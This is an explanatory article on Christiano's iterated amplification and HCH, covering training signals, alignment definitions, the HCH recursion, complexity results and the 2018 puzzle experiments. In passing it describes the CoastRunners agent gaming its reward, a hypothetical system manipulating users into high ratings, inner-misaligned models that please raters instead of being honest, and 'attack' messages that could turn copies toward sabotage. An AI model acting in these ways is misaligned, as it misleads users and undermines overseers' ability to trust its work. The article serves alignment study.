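# Iterated Amplification and HCH: How Recursive Decomposition Was Meant to Align AI, and Why Its Appeal Declined

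## Training AI on work that people cannot check

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even to judge. Paul Christiano worked out the idea in blog posts in the mid-2010s and later developed it at OpenAI. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current AI model, the model learns to give those better answers without help, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano gave the name HCH ("humans consulting HCH") to the ideal that this training would approach, a person consulting copies of themselves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) counted iterated amplification among the "major contenders." Much AI safety research has since moved to other approaches.

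Iterated amplification is meant to address a supervision problem. A learning system needs feedback on whether its work is good, and for some of the tasks people most want to delegate, it is not obvious who or what could give that feedback.

### Where a training signal comes from

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over many small steps. Each step needs a training signal, which indicates how good the model's last output was. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), machine learning theory usually assumes this signal is already available, but in practice it has to be supplied. It usually comes from one of three sources.

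Training is easiest when the right answer is known. A computer can count the score in a game of Go or check whether a list of numbers is in order, so it can produce as much training signal as needed with very little computation.

When no program can check the work, a person can demonstrate the task. In this approach, called imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce what the person did, for example labeling photographs or steering a robot by remote control.

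The third source is a person's rating of the model's work. Ratings usually feed into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Developers of language models use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since people can't rate every output, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings that people would give. EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025) describes the second stage as a search for the language model parameters that maximize the average of R(x, y), the reward model's score for a reply y to a prompt x, with the replies sampled from the language model itself. The search changes the parameters in small steps to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

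Some tasks fall outside all three. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the paper that introduced iterated amplification to machine learning researchers, sorted tasks by the source of their signal. They crossed this with the kind of training, where supervised learning means learning from examples paired with correct outputs:

| Source of the signal | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
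|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| A human | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
| Beyond human | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

Tasks in the bottom row, such as designing a transit system, are the problem. In principle, one could find out which of two designs serves a city better by building them and waiting, but Christiano and colleagues point out that each new piece of such evidence arrives with a ten-year delay. Training also needs a great deal of evidence. In the same paper, ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples to learn puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and there will never be that many cities to learn from.

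Demonstration works a little better, since human planners design transit systems and a model could learn to copy them. But it would also copy their errors. Human judgments about transit may be very far from the best possible ones, and there is no reason to expect a model that imitates them perfectly to do better.

The remaining option is to use ratings. A rater would have to weigh costs, likely ridership, breakdowns, disruption from construction and the needs of many groups of passengers, for one proposal after another. In practice the rater would judge each long planning document quickly, mostly by whether it looked convincing.

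The problem arises when people can neither do a task well nor tell good work from bad. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their examples include economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network, where no single person could take in everything the system observes. Difficulty alone does not cause the problem, because many hard tasks are easy to check. A person who could never beat a Go champion can still see who won.

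### What happens to a substitute measure

The usual response is to train on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with the goal. Proxies often work tolerably well, but optimising hard for one tends to break its connection to the goal. This problem is known as Goodhart's law.

The best-known case in RL is an agent (a model that takes actions) that OpenAI researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a secluded lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed, caught fire and drove the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher than human players,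 according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is optimal. Here they made going in circles the best policy, so the training had not malfunctioned. A stronger learner would presumably have found the lagoon sooner.

This failure happened in one game, did no harm, and was easy to notice, because anyone who watches the boat can see that it isn't racing. Nobody can check a transit plan that way, which is why Christiano and colleagues worried about proxies on larger tasks. They give the hypothetical example of a system that maximises user-reported satisfaction, which might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. RLHF raises the same worry, since the reward model is a proxy for people's ratings, which are themselves a proxy for good work.

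Inverse reinforcement learning skips the proxy and tries to infer what people want from how they behave. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would work for tasks beyond human scale. It would require a model of human thinking accurate enough to predict what people would prefer if they had no cognitive limits. Nobody observes those preferences directly, so no data could settle which model was right.

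### Alignment at an affordable price

The goal of all this is alignment, which researchers define in different ways. Christiano uses a narrow definition. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he defined "intent alignment" as the property that an AI is trying to do what its user wants it to do, which leaves aside how competent the AI is. An assistant who books a flight to the wrong airport is still aligned in this sense if it was an honest mistake, but not if they did it to collect a commission.

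Hubinger separates two ways that training can fail to produce such a system. Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective. The CoastRunners score fails that test. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. A model that pursues something else is inner misaligned. Suppose that developers reward a model for honest answers. Training might produce a model that aims at honesty, or one that aims at whatever the rater will accept. As long as the rater catches every lie, the two behave identically, so the developers cannot tell from the ratings which one they have. Iterated amplification is mainly an attempt to solve outer alignment. Hubinger complained that most of the literature on amplification and its rivals dealt with outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment.

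Christiano thought that leaving such tasks to people, or letting an AI advise while a person makes each decision, would avoid the difficulty only for a while. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) gives his summary of a research project on human oversight. In it, he conceded that meaningful human control can keep decisions tied to what the operator wants, but added that such control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable. An organisation that insists on it will lose ground to one that doesn't.

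Christiano therefore required a safe training method to be competitive, meaning that it must cost little more than the unsafe alternatives and work nearly as well. This requirement shaped everything he proposed afterwards. In a slide talk, Christiano (2017) gave the aim as producing aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", which would keep pace as the ingredients of AI improved. Without them, he argued, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, unaligned AI grows in influence, and society faces a legal and political problem instead of a technical one. That problem would be easier if technical work had narrowed the gap in cost, because a law or an industry agreement might plausibly cover a small gap, while a large one would tempt developers to cheat.

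Hubinger later split the requirement into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He judged iterated amplification to be competitive in each sense only under certain conditions. He thought a system trained by imitating people answering questions would probably be competitive at thinking tasks but probably not at tasks like fine motor control. He also thought it would fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that a large group of people, each handling a part, cannot reproduce. He based these judgments on argument, since nobody had built such a system at scale.

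Competitiveness makes supervision much harder, because the supervision has to be cheap enough to run throughout training and good enough to improve a model that already knows more than its supervisor. If competitiveness didn't matter, developers could answer the transit question by paying a large committee to study every proposal for a year.

### Christiano's bet

Christiano proposed increasing the supervisor's ability along with the model's. A person alone may be unable to judge a transit plan, but a person who can question the current model repeatedly may judge it slightly better than either could separately. If so, those judgments can train the next model, which helps the person judge better still, and so on.

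The improvement in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues argue that the collaboration need not be efficient and only has to help "at all". If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy, using ten copies is a very wasteful way to get an answer, but the answer is still useful for training. If each new model kept the full gain and each round added another 10%, 25 rounds would multiply performance about elevenfold, but neither condition is guaranteed.

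The method also assumes that no outside measure of success is needed. Similar methods had already produced very strong Go and chess programs. Such a program searches ahead to find better moves than it would choose without searching, then trains on those moves. But the rules of the game determine who won, and iterated amplification has no equivalent. The standard for a good answer about transit is implicit in how the person combines the answers to smaller questions. Combining them takes facts and also value judgments, such as how to compare one group's convenience with another's or which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to learn those values along with the skill. In theory, the method therefore avoids proxies, but it also has no final score to expose the mistake if the person combines the answers badly.

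According to OpenAI's announcement, the method works only if a person can split any piece of a task into smaller components and do the smallest ones unaided. In the network security case, a person defending a set of servers and routers would consider separately attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Splitting these further would eventually produce questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

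As a reason to expect that people can do this for real problems, Christiano and colleagues pointed to human organisations, which often do far better than any of their members alone. They thought that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. Each copy can start after the last has finished, so the work need not divide into parallel parts. They also thought the copies would have no careers or office politics, because training would have given them the single purpose of solving the problem in front of them. This last point is open to some doubt, because it assumes that training produces a model with the goal that the training rewarded, which inner misalignment would prevent.

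Christiano also had a more general reason for optimism. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, which inclined him to think that AI safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. That is a reason to try, but not much evidence about whether this particular method would succeed.

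### From the first posts to the present

Christiano introduced the name HCH in a January 2016 post, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and remarked there that he had already discussed many variants of the process. Serious criticism came before the first experiments. MIRI (2018), published that May by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, assessed his approach and included his replies. That spring Christiano also awarded cash prizes for arguments against his own scheme. The largest, $5,000 according to *Prize for probable problems*, went to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility (readiness to accept human correction) in small pieces. OpenAI's paper that October reported successful tests on five toy puzzles, but a hand-written program stood in for the human, so the tests could not show whether people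 can split up real problems. Ought, a non-profit research group, took up that question in experiments with human participants. Doubts about the theory accumulated through 2021, and effort then shifted towards other methods. By 2026 a long-standing critic was trying, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, to rescue one of Christiano's early intuitions, that an AI might do only what its supervisor would approve of, while rejecting as "a dead end" the research on how people would supervise such systems. That verdict blurs important distinctions between the part of the plan that failed, the part nobody ever tested, and the part other methods overtook.

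## HCH: a person consulting copies of themselves

Christiano bet that a person with enough help can judge work that nobody can judge alone. HCH puts no limit on that help. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), posted in January 2016, describes a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each of his questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine beside him. So Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is a recursive acronym, an idea Christiano credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

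As an equation:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, with access to HCH)

Here H(Q, with access to X) means the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can ask X questions. HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't directly give a way to compute an answer. Repeatedly replacing the HCH on the right with its definition produces a tree of people.

### A tree of short jobs

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a city should build a tram line along a road or run more buses there. Hugh asks the machine how many people would use each on a weekday, what each would cost over thirty years, and how construction would affect the shops.

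A separate copy of Hugh handles each question. The copy with the ridership question asks how many people live within ten minutes' walk of the road, what share of them take the bus, and how much ridership tends to rise when a tram replaces a bus. One level down, a copy checks a map against a census table and reports 40,000 residents. Another reports that one resident in ten takes the bus, and a third reports that trams attract about a quarter more riders. The ridership copy multiplies these figures and reports 4,000 riders by bus and 5,000 by tram. Hugh then decides whether the extra thousand riders justify the cost and disruption.

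The copies in this example can look things up. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* allows this for sources that change slowly, such as Wikipedia, because looking something up is then like asking any other question with a fixed answer.

Trees like this get large quickly. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree runs six levels below Hugh, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 people. If each person works for only an hour, together they do about 127 years of continuous work.

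How long Hugh would wait depends on the questions. If everyone can ask all ten at once, the answer could arrive after about seven hours, one for each level including Hugh's. If each question depends on the previous answer, the work has to happen in sequence and takes the full 127 years. The ideal version has no wait because the machine replies instantly. For real workers, Ought considered whether Hugh's clock should run while he waits. The whole tree would then have to finish within his hour, whereas stopping the clock would give him extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and bring in a new worker after each question to continue from the notes on the page.

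In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader asked what a tree of people ten levels deep could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could pass around references to stored data, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. Since every copy starts from the same state of mind, no one in the tree ever becomes fluent, and anything the tree learns has to be passed on in messages.

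### A definition of good judgment

Christiano was looking for a precise target for an AI to aim at. Hugh's first reaction to the tram question would be a poor target, because Hugh makes mistakes. His conclusion after thinking it through properly would be a better one, but that is hard to define precisely, and HCH was an attempt to do so. Christiano called it the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but conceded that it had plenty of problems. In an earlier wording, which survives in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he more bluntly called it "a pretty problematic model".

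The idea is older than the name HCH. *Epistemology of HCH* traces it to a post in which Christiano defined his "considered judgment" on a question as what he would say after working for a few days with an oracle. The oracle could tell him his considered judgment on any other question, so the definition is circular in the same way as HCH.

A rival definition, coherent extrapolated volition, defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of good judgment, but it doesn't describe anything an engineer could build. As *Epistemology of HCH* points out, HCH is somewhere between a philosophical idea and a practical scheme, because it describes a structure that a program could approximate. The disadvantage is that HCH's definition doesn't guarantee its good qualities.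 Extrapolated volition takes account of all the facts by definition, but someone has to argue that a tree of people working for an hour each would do so.

HCH also depends on who Hugh is and how long each copy gets, so a tree of copies of one person may disagree with a tree of copies of another. Christiano hoped for good results only when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". Even a wise person might not behave as the definition requires. *Epistemology of HCH*, adapting an argument Joe Collman made about debate, suggests that a Hugh who cares about the world might ignore a trivial question and reply with something more valuable, such as a cure for a disease. That reply might be admirable, but it would not be his enlightened judgment on the question.

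### Too many solutions

A more technical defect is that the equation for HCH doesn't always have exactly one solution. The equation x = x/2 + 1 has only the solution 2, but every number satisfies x = x. If Hugh passes each question to the machine unchanged, the equation for HCH reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any answer satisfies, and the tree goes down forever without anyone working on the question.

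A more worrying case came up in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose a text is so persuasive that anyone who receives it from the machine repeats it as their own answer. If the machine always returns this text, Hugh returns it too, so the equation holds. The equation may also hold for a machine that gives sensible advice about trams, in which case both machines would fit the definition for the same Hugh. Christiano agreed that the definition can allow a whole class of solutions, and said that if one of them is bad, someone has to rule it out.

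There may also be no solution. If Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and saying the opposite, no fixed answer satisfies the equation.

These problems arise when a chain of questions never reaches someone who answers without asking. One of the commenters suggested that Hugh should only ask questions that are smaller than his own in some definite sense, so that every chain has to end. A depth limit has the same effect without relying on Hugh's discipline:

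HCH₀(Q) = H(Q, with no machine)

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, with access to HCHₙ₋₁)

Each line depends only on the line before, so there is exactly one HCH₆ for a given Hugh, provided he would always respond to the same situation the same way. The persuasive text can no longer be its own source, although it could still appear if one of the copies thought of it. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the answers settle as the tree grows, since the Hugh who always says the opposite would change his answer with every extra level.

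A depth limit allows as much consultation for easy questions as for hard ones, while a budget lets Hugh decide how much each question gets. He might start with 1,000 consultations, allow up to 600 for the ridership question and up to 300 for the cost question, and keep the rest. In Ought's version, which follows Christiano's own code, each copy reports how much of its share it used, and Hugh can use whatever is left. The tree has to end because the budget shrinks at each step.

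### Versions that someone could build

No one can consult a million copies of a person, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that use actual algorithms. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is the output A produces when its reward is the evaluation of a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.

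HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH, but developers can collect training data only for HCHᴾ. They can give a person the current predictor, record what the person says with its help, and train on that. Nobody can observe what the infinite tree would say. The drawback, as Christiano noted, is that HCHᴾ will generally predict less well. The reinforcement learning version has the same trade-off. According to the Arbital text, an algorithm that maximised the score HCH itself would give seemed much more likely to act well, but developers can't train it because nobody can supply HCH's scores.

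None of these systems can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm but HCHᴾ probably could not. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

Other changes affect how the copies communicate. In the original version, now called weak HCH, Hugh sends a copy one question and gets back one answer. If the answer is "5,000 riders", he can't ask that copy whether the figure includes students. He has to send a new question to a copy who has never seen the problem.

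Strong HCH removes this restriction and also allows references. In Ought's explanation, when Hugh sends a message to a copy, he receives a reply and a pointer, which is a label for the copy's state after replying. He can send a follow-up to that label, or return to an earlier label and ask something different, as though the later conversation hadn't happened. Real people don't have saved states, so in practice a new worker would read the record of the conversation and continue it.

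Pointers can also stand for data. In Ought's example, a person who wants to know 351 × 5019 asks for 300 × 5019 as one part. With pointers, the next copy could see only a request to multiply two labelled values, which it can open or pass on unopened. This matters little for multiplication but a great deal for a list of a million items, which nobody could read in the time available. A person could still help sort the list by opening a few entries and passing on the rest.

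### What the tree could compute

The effect of pointers is clearest in computer science, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. Hubinger (2020) applied this classification to HCH and its rivals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He replaced Hugh with a program that can do only a feasible amount of work itself but can consult the trained model, and he assumed that training had produced a perfect model. He then looked for the hardest class of problems for which some strategy for Hugh would guarantee correct answers. He later raised the result for weak HCH in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

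| What the model imitates | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | P | Those where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Those where the work may grow exponentially with size |
| Strong HCH | R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program always settles eventually |

These are lower bounds, so a method might do better. In debate, two AIs argue and a person judges. On the same measure, it reaches PSPACE, a complexity class between P and EXP.

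Hugh and his copies simulate a computer in these proofs. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each copy receives a message with the complete state of a computation, including all of its memory, carries out one step and sends the result to the next copy. The chain can be enormously long, but the memory has to fit in one message, which limits the method to PSPACE. The follow-up proof avoids sending the memory. Each copy instead answers a question, such as what a particular memory cell contained after step i. The answer depends on a few facts about step i − 1, so the copy asks other copies for those, and so on back to the start, where the memory's contents are known. The messages contain only step numbers and memory positions, which are short even when the numbers are huge (10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits). Strong HCH goes further because copies can pass the whole memory by reference, so its size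 doesn't matter.

In the follow-up's strategy, the number of copies in the tree at least doubles with each step of the simulated computer, so 100 steps would take more than 10³⁰ copies unless the copies could share answers. Several readers doubted that complexity classes were a good guide to what people can do. One pointed out that he could solve tiny cases of a problem that is hard in general but could not multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication counts as easy. Complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, but a person has limited time. The same reader found the proof for debate more persuasive because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is how he expected real debates to work. He didn't expect anyone to use HCH to simulate a computer. Hubinger replied that the proofs were something like analogies, useful for getting a sense of how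 powerful each proposal is in theory.

That seems the right weight to give them. They rule out the objection that a tree of people with limited time must be limited in what it can work out. They don't help with the tram question, because nobody has a procedure for answering it that Hugh could follow.

### Hugh as a thinker and Hugh as a clerk

In these proofs, Hugh applies a fixed rule to a small piece of information, which any careful clerk could do. When he considers trams, he is a thoughtful person with an hour to spend, who reads the whole question, notices if it contains a typing error or seems sinister, and uses common sense. People who find HCH reassuring usually have this thoughtful person in mind. Every message is in ordinary language, so others could check it, and a well-meaning person chose every step.

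Christiano came to think that this Hugh was not secure enough. In *Universality and security amplification*, he distinguished chance failures from failures caused by a message. If one copy in a million fails by chance, the others can outvote it. But an argument that would persuade Hugh to sabotage the work would persuade every copy who read it. Christiano called such a message an attack, and the copies in a very large tree have many chances to encounter one.

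His remedy, which became known as low-bandwidth oversight, was to let each copy see too little information to contain an attack. This assumes that attacks have to be fairly complicated. If copies always split complicated questions into simpler ones and never read anything above a certain level of complexity, they never read an attack.

To make this precise, Christiano imagined a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that this person produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), so rarer questions count as more complex. Half the time, the person makes up a question and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. A subquestion that arises from many different questions is therefore more common and counts as simpler. For example, "when did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great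 Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent (one bit for the half, four for the choice among 16) to be simpler than the parent. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition, but he thought it showed that splitting could reliably make questions simpler.

He was comfortable assuming that 10⁸ such questions would contain no attack, uncomfortable assuming this of 10³⁰, and unsure where in between the danger would begin. Testers could check roughly the lower number. He estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a working year, that ten people could produce about two million, and that deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. For comparison, a vocabulary of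 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases. In such a tree nobody would read the question about the tram, and a copy might see only a request to compare two labelled items.

Limiting Hugh to such small inputs gives up much of what made him worth copying. Christiano accepted that some skills would be lost, such as a translator's feel for a whole sentence, and hoped that the tree could make up for them by consulting outside experts. The limit also changes the reason for trusting the result. With only 10⁸ possible inputs, a table of Hugh's responses could replace him. The good judgment would then have to come from the rules for splitting questions, which someone would have to get right beforehand. That is close to programming the reasoning by hand, which learning from people was supposed to make unnecessary. Christiano thought that if amplification worked at all, it was about equally likely to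 rest on a small set of principles that people understood or on something messier learned from human examples.

Hugh's common sense is therefore a reason to trust only a tree of thoughtful people, and the limit on what he reads is a reason to trust only a tree of clerks. An argument for HCH can't rely on both, because nobody has proposed a system that has both advantages.

### Splitting the safety question

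HCH is useful even though nobody will ever build it, because it divides the question of whether iterated amplification would produce a safe model into two easier ones. The first is whether HCH would give safe answers, and the second is whether the trained model would be close enough to HCH to share that safety.

Whether HCH is safe depends on people and how they work together. Researchers can study this without machine learning, by argument or by having real people answer questions in a tree. Whether a trained model behaves like HCH is a question about training, including how errors build up and whether inner misalignment occurs. A model might imitate HCH perfectly and still be dangerous because HCH gives dangerous answers. Or HCH might be safe, but the model might agree with it on every training question and behave differently on others.

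A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that the gap between HCH and the model can't be closed. Perfect versions of these methods would solve problems that no physical machine can solve, so any real machine will fall short of them, and an argument that the perfect version is safe doesn't show that the machine is. Hubinger agreed that the argument doesn't necessarily apply to the real machine, but he denied that this necessarily counted against the methods. He said researchers would need to find guarantees that still hold when training falls short of the ideal.

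## How iterated amplification trains a model

Iterated amplification approximates HCH one level at a time. Christiano and colleagues implemented it as a training program in 2018 and tested it on puzzles.

### One level of help

H is the human expert, who has the role Hugh had in HCH, and X is the model being trained. When H answers a question by asking X subquestions, the two form a system called Amplifyᴴ(X). X is trained to give the same answers as this system.

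A question often comes with background material, called the context. For a question about the largest risks in carrying out a design, the context might be a hundred-page design document. X takes in the whole context, but H may be unable to, so H looks up small pieces of it and asks X about the rest.

Training X takes far more answers than a person could supply, so a second model, H′, learns to do H's job. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to choose subquestions and combine the replies. Four processes run at the same time:

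1. H answers questions with X's help. The program draws a question Q at random, H asks a subquestion Q₁, and X replies with A₁. After a fixed number k of these exchanges, H gives a final answer A. The program stores the whole record (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ trains on the stored records to predict what H did at each point, including the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program keeps only each question and its final answer, (Q, A).
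4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, so that it can go straight from Q to A.

H has to keep providing new examples for H′ throughout training. X's replies are nonsense at first and improve later, so the situations that H′ has to handle keep changing.

### Thirteen shuffles

One of the puzzles can be pictured as a machine that shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, so that a card in position x always moves to position σ(x). The function σ is a permutation, and applying its 13th power, σ¹³, to x gives the card's position after 13 shuffles. The context is the list of 64 moves, and H can look up any single move.

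H splits the problem by halving the number of shuffles:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

The second line adds one more shuffle when the number is odd, so 13 splits into 6, 6 and 1. To find out where a card in position 5 ends up, H asks X where it will be after six shuffles. If X's answer is 41, H asks where a card in position 41 will be after six more. If that answer is 9, H looks up the single move from position 9 and reports the result. Six shuffles likewise split into three and three, and H can work out three shuffles without X by looking up three single moves.

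X learns these in the opposite order. Its first replies are random, so H can answer only questions about two or three shuffles. X learns to copy those answers, and H can then use X to answer questions about four to seven shuffles.

| Round | Shuffles X can handle by the end | How H gets the answers that X trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | Looks up single moves |
| 2 | 4–7 | Asks X about 2 or 3 shuffles, twice |
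| 3 | 8–15, including 13 | Asks X about 4 to 7 shuffles, twice |
| 4 | 16–31 | Asks X about 8 to 15 shuffles, twice |
| 5 | 32–63 | Asks X about 16 to 31 shuffles, twice |

For odd numbers, H also looks up one more move. The rounds overlap in practice, because all four processes run continuously.

The table also shows why X always learns from answers slightly better than its own. Once X can handle six shuffles, H and X together can handle 13, although X alone can't. When X has learned 13, they can handle 26 and 27. In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the combined system, because it was learning to imitate that system.

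The combined system was in turn slightly less accurate than X on the easier questions, because a correct answer about 13 shuffles requires two correct answers about six. If X is right 98% of the time about six shuffles, and its mistakes are independent, H will be right about 96% of the time about 13. If errors compounded this way at every level, a 1% error rate on two or three shuffles would grow to about 15% on 32 or more. X therefore has to be very accurate on easy questions to be much help with hard ones.

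X also has to be trained on the subquestions. If the program chose each number of shuffles from 2 to 63 equally often, only about 3% of the questions would involve two or three shuffles, and more than half would involve at least 32. Christiano and colleagues instead gave each of the five ranges in the table an equal share of the questions. This is easy for a puzzle with known rules, but for a real task the designers would have to work out which subquestions people would ask and make sure that X trained on them.

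Training can be unstable when the targets keep changing, so the program used an average of X's recent versions to help H′. This seemed to make training steadier in early trials.

### What happens to the tree

The full decomposition of the question about 13 shuffles is a small tree with 13 single moves at the bottom, but the program never builds it. Each training example contains one split, and X's replies replace the rest of the tree below it. At the end, the developers keep X and discard H′ and the splitting procedure. X then answers questions in one step, ideally approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say.

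Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because splitting an interesting problem into independent parts can be much less efficient than considering it whole. X may learn its own method. With the cards, for example, it might learn which positions form a loop and count 13 places along it.

Throwing away the tree also means X takes little compute to run. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, argues that it is reasonable to expect the finished model to need about as much compute to run as an ordinary RL system, because it is also a learned model, only trained in an unusual way. The post leaves open whether the training would take a practical amount of compute.

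No model can compress every exponentially large tree of subproblems into a single step. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses multiplication as an example. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continue until only single digits and tens remain. But a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers generally makes this harder.

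An imperfect compression may still be useful. Evans and colleagues point out that AlphaZero does not play Go or chess perfectly but plays very well compared with people. They also suggest using the slower combined system whenever X's quick answer is doubtful, which would lose some of the time saved by compression.

### No final score

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) compared iterated amplification with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. AlphaGo Zero learned to predict, for a given position, which move it would eventually choose and which player would win. It used these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, then trained its move predictions to match the search's result. Better predictions made the search stronger, which provided better moves to learn from. The search does the job that H and the copies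 of X do in iterated amplification.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won each game. A reader commenting on Christiano's post pointed out that a game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. The program therefore had reliable information about success from the start, whereas iterated amplification relies only on H's method.

Suppose the programmer forgot the extra shuffle for odd numbers. H would then split 13 shuffles into six and six, and three into one and one. X would learn to report a card's position after eight shuffles for every number from 8 to 15. It would get better at matching its training answers as usual, and nothing in the training would reveal the mistake. Anyone could find it by following a card by hand, but a similar mistake about transit would be much harder to catch.

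Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running the experiments. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first published in October 2017, argues that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting a system that is already close to aligned "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned.

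### Five puzzles

The experiments used five puzzles and a separate model for each. The puzzles started at size 8, such as a shuffle of eight cards, and grew to size 64. Whenever X got at least 85% of its training answers right, the program made the puzzles larger.

| Puzzle | What X had to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
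| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeating the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of steps between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |

Some puzzles split less neatly than the shuffle. To find the distance between two points in a network, H first checks whether a link joins them directly. If not, H asks X for the first stop on the way, checks that this stop is one step away, asks X for the remaining distance, and adds one.

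When asked for the first stop, H can only ask X the same question. H compares X's suggestion with either a second suggestion from X or a random neighbouring point, and chooses the one that is closer to the destination according to X's answers. X therefore starts from random guesses and improves by comparing them. If X's answers are inconsistent or inconclusive, H answers with a question mark.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Iterated amplification came close to those models' accuracy on all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower. OpenAI said the aim was to match ordinary supervised learning with less information, rather than to beat it.

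Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert, H. This reduced only the expert's work, because X still trained on a very large number of examples, which H′ produced. Producing each example took between three and ten calls to X and H′, and X trained on each one about ten times. Producing the examples therefore took about as much computation as training on them, which roughly doubled the total. The program produced them on a separate machine, so training took no longer.

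The results are good evidence on the point that worried Christiano about AlphaGo Zero, because training stayed stable even though X was learning from a moving target and never saw the correct answers to the full questions. But H was a hand-written program that already contained a working rule for splitting each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy ways they might do it. OpenAI said it had not yet used real people because they would introduce complications, but it planned to do so later.

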